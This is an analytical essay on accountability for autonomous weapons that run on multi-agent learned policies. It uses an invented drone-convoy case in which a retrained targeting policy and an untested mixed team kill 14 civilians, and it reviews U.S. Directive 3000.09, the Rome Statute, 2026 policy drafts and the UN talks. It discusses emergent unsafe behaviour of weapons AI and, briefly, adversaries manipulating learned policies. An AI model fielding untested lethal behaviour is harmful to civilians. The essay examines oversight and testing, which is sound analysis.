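The demand for foresight may also be too strict, because people can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular case. Suppose a commander knows that a policy mistakes a bus for an army lorry once in 200 sightings on average. They can't predict which bus it will attack, but the chance of at least one mistake in 200 sightings is 63 per cent.

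Some critics hold that deploying an unpredictable system is itself culpable. They argue that ignorance of what the policy would do is no excuse, because the people who deployed it knew they couldn't predict its behavior. This is persuasive when the risk was unreasonable. But if the army had tested the policy thoroughly, and the only alternative was an artillery barrage that would probably have killed more civilians, then deploying the policy was the right decision and there is still nobody to blame for the deaths it caused.

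When a soldier selects targets badly, investigators can question the soldier. If a learned policy takes over that job, they no longer have that person to question, which is a real loss even if the policy makes fewer mistakes. Critics can reply that war has always included accidents for which no one was to blame, such as a shell with a faulty fuse that its makers had inspected properly, but a fuse doesn't take over a soldier's job of selecting targets.

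### Ten drones and a convoy

An invented case makes the argument easier to judge. Ten drones hunt enemy supply lorries at night along 12 kilometres of valley road. Six come from supplier A and four from supplier B. All ten follow a written rule that cancels an attack if at least three drones object, but learned policies determine when a drone objects.

A's drones have better cameras. When the suppliers trained their policies together, A's drones learned to object whenever their camera software put the chance that a target was civilian above about 20 per cent. B's drones learned not to object, because a second objection added no reward. The team did well, so nobody noticed that B's drones had learned this.

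The army then complained that the drones cancelled too many good attacks. Supplier A retrained its policy so that it objected only above about 60 per cent. A tester simulated the new policy in teams of ten A drones, where at least three usually got a clear view of any civilians. It completed 300 trials without a wrongful attack. Nine days later the army loaded the new policy onto the six A drones and sent them out with B's four.

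At 02:40 the team finds eleven buses and lorries carrying families out of a village. The six A drones estimate the chance that the vehicles are civilian at 70, 45, 40, 35, 30 and 25 per cent, so only one registers an objection. An alert gives the operator 20 seconds to call off the attack, but the operator is busy with another alert and does nothing. Two drones from each supplier fire, and 14 people die.

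*The commander* had authorised attacks on military vehicles on that road between 2 and 4 a.m., after intelligence reported that the civilians had left. If the briefing mentioned that the new version had never flown with B's drones, the commander took a risk that a day of simulation could have reduced. If it only described the drones as "tested and cleared", the commander has a fairly good excuse, and the inquiry should turn to whoever wrote the briefing.

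The operator had little real control. Automation bias may partly explain why the operator didn't respond, but a second alert also explains part of it. Unless the screen clearly showed buses, the people who decided to treat no answer as consent bear more of the blame than the operator.

The tester ran 300 trials without a failure, which rules out a failure rate above 1 per cent, but only for teams made up only of A drones. A report that stated this limit would have competently answered a narrow question, but one that cleared the update for all operations would have been wrong, and the commander would have had no way of knowing about the error.

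Supplier A knew that it had made its drones less likely to object. A release note promising "fewer false alarms" would have been true but badly misleading. Supplier B had changed nothing, but simulating its drones without A's would have shown that they never objected. A supplier's responsibility also depends on how much say it has over the customer's use of the product. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Terms like these move responsibility for the choice of mission towards the government, but a supplier still has to disclose what it changed.

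The state bought drones from two suppliers and wanted fast updates, but it did not require the drones to be tested together after updates. It may be that no official decided against joint testing, because nobody was responsible for requesting it.

In this version of the case, the conclusion that nobody is responsible looks false. A simulation of the mixed team would probably have exposed the problem, and several people could have asked for one. The mismatch in scale is still troubling, since each person made a modest mistake and together they killed 14 people.

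The argument is stronger if everyone involved was more careful. Suppose the army had tested the mixed team 3,000 times in varied conditions without a wrongful attack, and the convoy was a rare exception. Nobody would then deserve much blame. So the argument applies best to rare failures of well-tested policies. Because these methods are so new, failures of poorly tested policies are probably more common.

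### Blame, crime, command and the state

Moral blame is only one form of responsibility, and the legal forms have different tests.

| | Who can bear it | What has to be true | In the convoy case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral blame | People, and perhaps organisations | Someone chose badly without a good excuse | Likely for whoever cleared the mixed team |
| Criminal liability | Mainly individuals | Someone committed an offence, usually with intent or knowledge | A war crime is unlikely; neglect of duty is possible |
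| Command responsibility | Commanders and other superiors | Their forces committed crimes that they should have prevented or punished | Fails unless a subordinate committed a crime |
| State responsibility | The state | Its forces broke an international obligation | The most promising claim |

The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, which nobody did here. It is also a crime to launch an attack knowing that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive, but the commander believed there were no civilians on the road. National law can cover more conduct. U.S. military law, for example, punishes dereliction of duty, including through neglect, so an officer who skipped a required test could face that charge, but the conviction would be for skipping the test, not for killing anyone.

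Article 28 of the Rome Statute can hold military commanders criminally responsible for crimes they "should have known" about, but its conditions are demanding. Forces under the commander's effective control must have committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction, as a result of the commander's failure to control them properly. The commander must have known, or should have known, that those forces were committing such crimes or were about to. The commander must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes, stop them or report them for investigation.

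A drone has no intent, so it can't commit the crime that Article 28 presupposes, even if a court were willing to count drones as "forces". The article could apply if the operator had recognised the buses and deliberately let the attack continue, and the commander had ignored reports of the operator doing this before. The United States is not a party to the statute, although customary international law contains a similar doctrine.

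Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* raises a related problem with command responsibility. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it searches the area for them one by one. If its attacks then violate the law of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target could be held responsible.

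A state can be responsible for harm even if no individual is found guilty. Under the articles drafted by the UN's International Law Commission, a state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces even when they exceed their orders, so a government can't avoid responsibility by saying that its software acted unexpectedly. But someone still has to show that the state broke a rule. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Deploying an updated team of agents without testing them together arguably breaches that duty, but an honest mistake made after taking every feasible precaution may not.

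If the state is responsible, it owes reparation, which can include compensation. Reparation matters to the victims' families, but state responsibility does not send anyone to prison, and people can rarely sue a foreign state over what its forces did in a war.

### When no single drone made the difference

Investigators often ask whether a harm would have happened without a particular act. If they apply this test to each of the ten drones separately, none counts as a cause. One drone objected, and a second objection would not have stopped the attack. Two missiles hit the leading bus, and either alone would have destroyed it. The credit-assignment problem in training is similar, because a method that changes one agent's action at a time can leave every agent without credit for a joint result.

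The answer changes when the investigators vary groups of drones or whole versions of the software:

| Change | Drones objecting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Attack |
| One silent drone objects | 2 | Attack |
| Any two silent drones object | 3 | Cancelled |
| A's drones run the old version | 6 | Cancelled |
| B's drones run a version trained without A's | 5 | Cancelled |

Nine drones stayed silent, and the convoy would have been saved if any two of them had objected. There are 36 such pairs, so looking for the guilty drone is pointless. The policy version is a better unit to investigate, because all six A drones carry the same one and changing it changes all six decisions. The last two rows also show that the attack depended on both suppliers' software. B's drones never objected, which was harmless while A's drones objected readily but made A's new version dangerous.

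The combination resulted from human decisions, particularly the decision to fly the new version with B's drones without testing them together. So when a group of learned policies causes harm, it can be hard to trace the cause to individual drones but still fairly easy to trace it to the people who put the group together. Real cases would be less clear, because few teams cancel attacks by a written rule with a fixed threshold.

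### Records that would let investigators trace the cause

None of this analysis is possible without good records. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that decision-support software keep logs and readable traces of its reasoning. A MARL policy normally has no written reasoning to keep, so its logs have to contain enough for investigators to run it again:

- *Versions.* Each drone needs a record of exactly which policy, camera software and safety monitor it carried. For each policy, the supplier should keep the reward, the simulator version, the random starting point and the partners it trained with. The partners matter most here, because they explain B's silence.
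- *Inputs and outputs.* The log should contain the numbers that entered the network, including messages from other drones, as well as the action probabilities and the action chosen. If the policy picks actions partly at random, investigators also need the random numbers.
- *Timing.* The drones' clocks must agree. Otherwise nobody can tell whether an objection arrived before or after the first missile left.
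- *Human control.* Investigators need to know what the operator's screen showed, when it showed it, and which orders the drones received and carried out.
- *Decisions on paper.* These include test reports, release notes, waivers and the name of whoever approved each update for each team.

Storing the network's inputs is a small problem. A policy that takes in 1,000 four-byte numbers ten times a second receives 144 megabytes an hour, though video takes far more. Getting the data back is harder, because a crash may destroy a drone's memory and a jammed drone can't transmit its data. Armies would also have to encrypt the logs, because an enemy who recovered them could learn how the policy works.

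With these records, investigators can run two kinds of replay. In an exact replay, they feed the recorded inputs into the same version of the policy and check that it chooses the same actions. This confirms that the drone carried the version on file, and it needs no simulator. In a "what if" replay, they change something, such as the version. They can still use the recorded inputs to see what the old version would have done at 02:40. But once one drone acts differently, the others receive different inputs, which a simulator has to supply, so the rest of the replay is only as reliable as the simulator.

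### Directive 3000.09 as it stands

The main U.S. policy on such weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It counts a weapon system as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further operator input. The convoy drones would qualify, even though the operator could call off an attack. A semi-autonomous system attacks only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

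Autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The exceptions include supervised systems that defend bases or ships, but not drones that hunt vehicles along a road. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

The directive requires the weapons it covers to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define that phrase or require a person to approve each attack. According to Just Security, the United States explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. People who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, but the directive itself sets no penalties.

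Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the problem of accountability and to other problems. Outsiders also can't easily check how well it works. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about the reviews, the Pentagon declined to comment on any particular weapon.

The testing rules are more specific, and some of them fit MARL well. Tests must include an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", which describes B's learned silence. After initial operational testing, the department must test further changes to check that they haven't weakened critical safety features. Supplier A's update weakened one, so a conscientious tester could have used this rule to insist on more trials.

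The directive requires a new senior review if changes to the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved, so that the system falls outside that approval. It doesn't define "substantially", and supplier A could honestly describe its update as an adjustment to one learned habit. The list doesn't include a change of teammates, so if officials had approved A's drones and B's drones separately, the directive wouldn't clearly require them to review the pair.

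### Legal review after retraining

Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined the protocol, but it reviews weapons under its own rules, and Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of an intended "acquisition, procurement, or modification".

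This procedure is awkward to apply to retraining. The aircraft, missile and warhead stay the same, and the code outside the network may too, but retraining can change how well the weapon distinguishes civilians from soldiers, which is one of the main things the lawyers have to judge. They can't learn this by reading the new network, so their review depends on test results. In the convoy case, the lawyers would have seen 300 clean trials and might well have approved the update.

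A full legal review after every weekly update isn't realistic. The original review could instead set measurable limits, such as how often the drones may attack civilian vehicles in a fixed set of simulated encounters, flying with the partners they'll have in war. A retrained version would keep its approval unless it exceeded those limits, in which case lawyers would review it again. The set would have to include doubtful cases like the convoy, where the number of objections from A's drones fell from six to one.

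### The revision due in September 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the secretary of war 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and called for a review every year after that. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) had listed January 2023 as the date of the latest update, and there is no public sign of a newer one as of early December. The department may have missed the deadline or updated the directive without publishing it, so outsiders cannot tell what a revised version requires.

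The memorandum lists the White House's aims for the revision, which include faster adoption of AI, the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", testing, and respect for the chain of command. It also makes commanders "responsible and accountable", but that sentence refers to free speech, unlawful surveillance and the civil liberties of Americans, so it doesn't establish who is accountable for a convoy abroad.

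Another clause would help in the convoy case. Under it, no company may have the ability to "materially modify" an AI system that the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If the Pentagon applied this to retrained policies, an official would have to approve each significant update, and investigators would know whom to ask about it.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego objected in a letter to Hegseth, arguing that a hurried revision could weaken safeguards and lead to the deaths of U.S. troops and civilians in host countries (Gallego, 2026). The United States could also lose bases or overflight rights after an incident, which would give enemies a reason to cause one by manipulating a hastily fielded system. That risk is plausible for learned policies, since trained adversaries reliably trigger blunders in Go programs. Gallego asked six questions,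 including how the new directive would prevent friendly fire.

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence policy bill for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June. According to Liang, the draft would write the existing review process into law and require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". People would have to be able to supervise the systems, intervene and take manual control, and the systems would have to record "target selection data and logic". The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

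The repository could be the most useful part. If an earlier patrol had nearly attacked a bus after the same update, a shared record of it might have led the army to ground the drones in time. The requirement to record "logic" is harder to meet with a neural network, and the best an army can do is probably to keep enough data for an exact replay.

The draft is weaker on human judgement. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the text doesn't say what such judgement would look like. "Ultimate responsibility" could also simply be assigned to whoever was on duty. The operator in the convoy case had formal authority to intervene, but had 20 seconds and two alerts.

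The House committee's version is less detailed and mostly tells the Pentagon to update the directive. In the summer, Liang said it was uncertain whether the Senate provisions would get through Congress. Liang also notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut by two-thirds the office that the Senate draft relies on to check the testing. The department plans to bring its scattered drone efforts under an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

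### The UN decision of November 2026

Other governments use different standards. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, lists several. Britain uses the phrase "appropriate human oversight", while NATO's principles include the wording "clear human responsibility shall apply". In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control". Each phrase could be read to permit or forbid the convoy patrol, depending on whether a 20-second chance to object satisfies it.

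On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they did not commit to binding rules. The convention's 128 parties make decisions by consensus, so any one can block a text. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had unsuccessfully proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability.

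NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) describes the result as two years in which countries can suggest rules, which may be binding or optional. The decision therefore starts a drafting process but creates no new duties, so if the convoy attack happened tomorrow, the same law would apply as before the meeting.

### Weapons but not plans

Suppose a headquarters runs the same policies in a simulator to plan strikes, instead of using them to control the ten drones. The software recommends attacking vehicles on the valley road at 02:40, an officer approves, and crewed aircraft carry out the strike. The same families die because of the same learned mistake, but Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover the planning software because the directive applies only to weapon systems.

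The directive draws an odd boundary. It covers software that cues or prioritises targets if that software is part of a weapon, but, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out, it does not cover separate software that offers commanders ranked courses of action. It also excludes unarmed platforms, so if A's drones had been unarmed scouts, someone could have argued that their update needed no review under it, even though the team relied on them to recognise civilians. The UN talks also concern weapons, and would probably not cover a planning tool whose output a person must approve.

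The law of war binds the officer who approves a strike, even if software helped plan it, and the state is responsible for the strike. Gallego mentions decision-support systems in two of six questions. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to cover these systems and to require a legal review and a specific person in the chain of command who is accountable for each engagement.

Naming a person as accountable would prevent everyone from assuming that someone else had checked. It would be fair only if that person had the time, information and authority to refuse. An officer who approved the valley-road plan in two minutes, from a map that showed no civilians, would be easy to identify but might have had no realistic chance of noticing the mistake.
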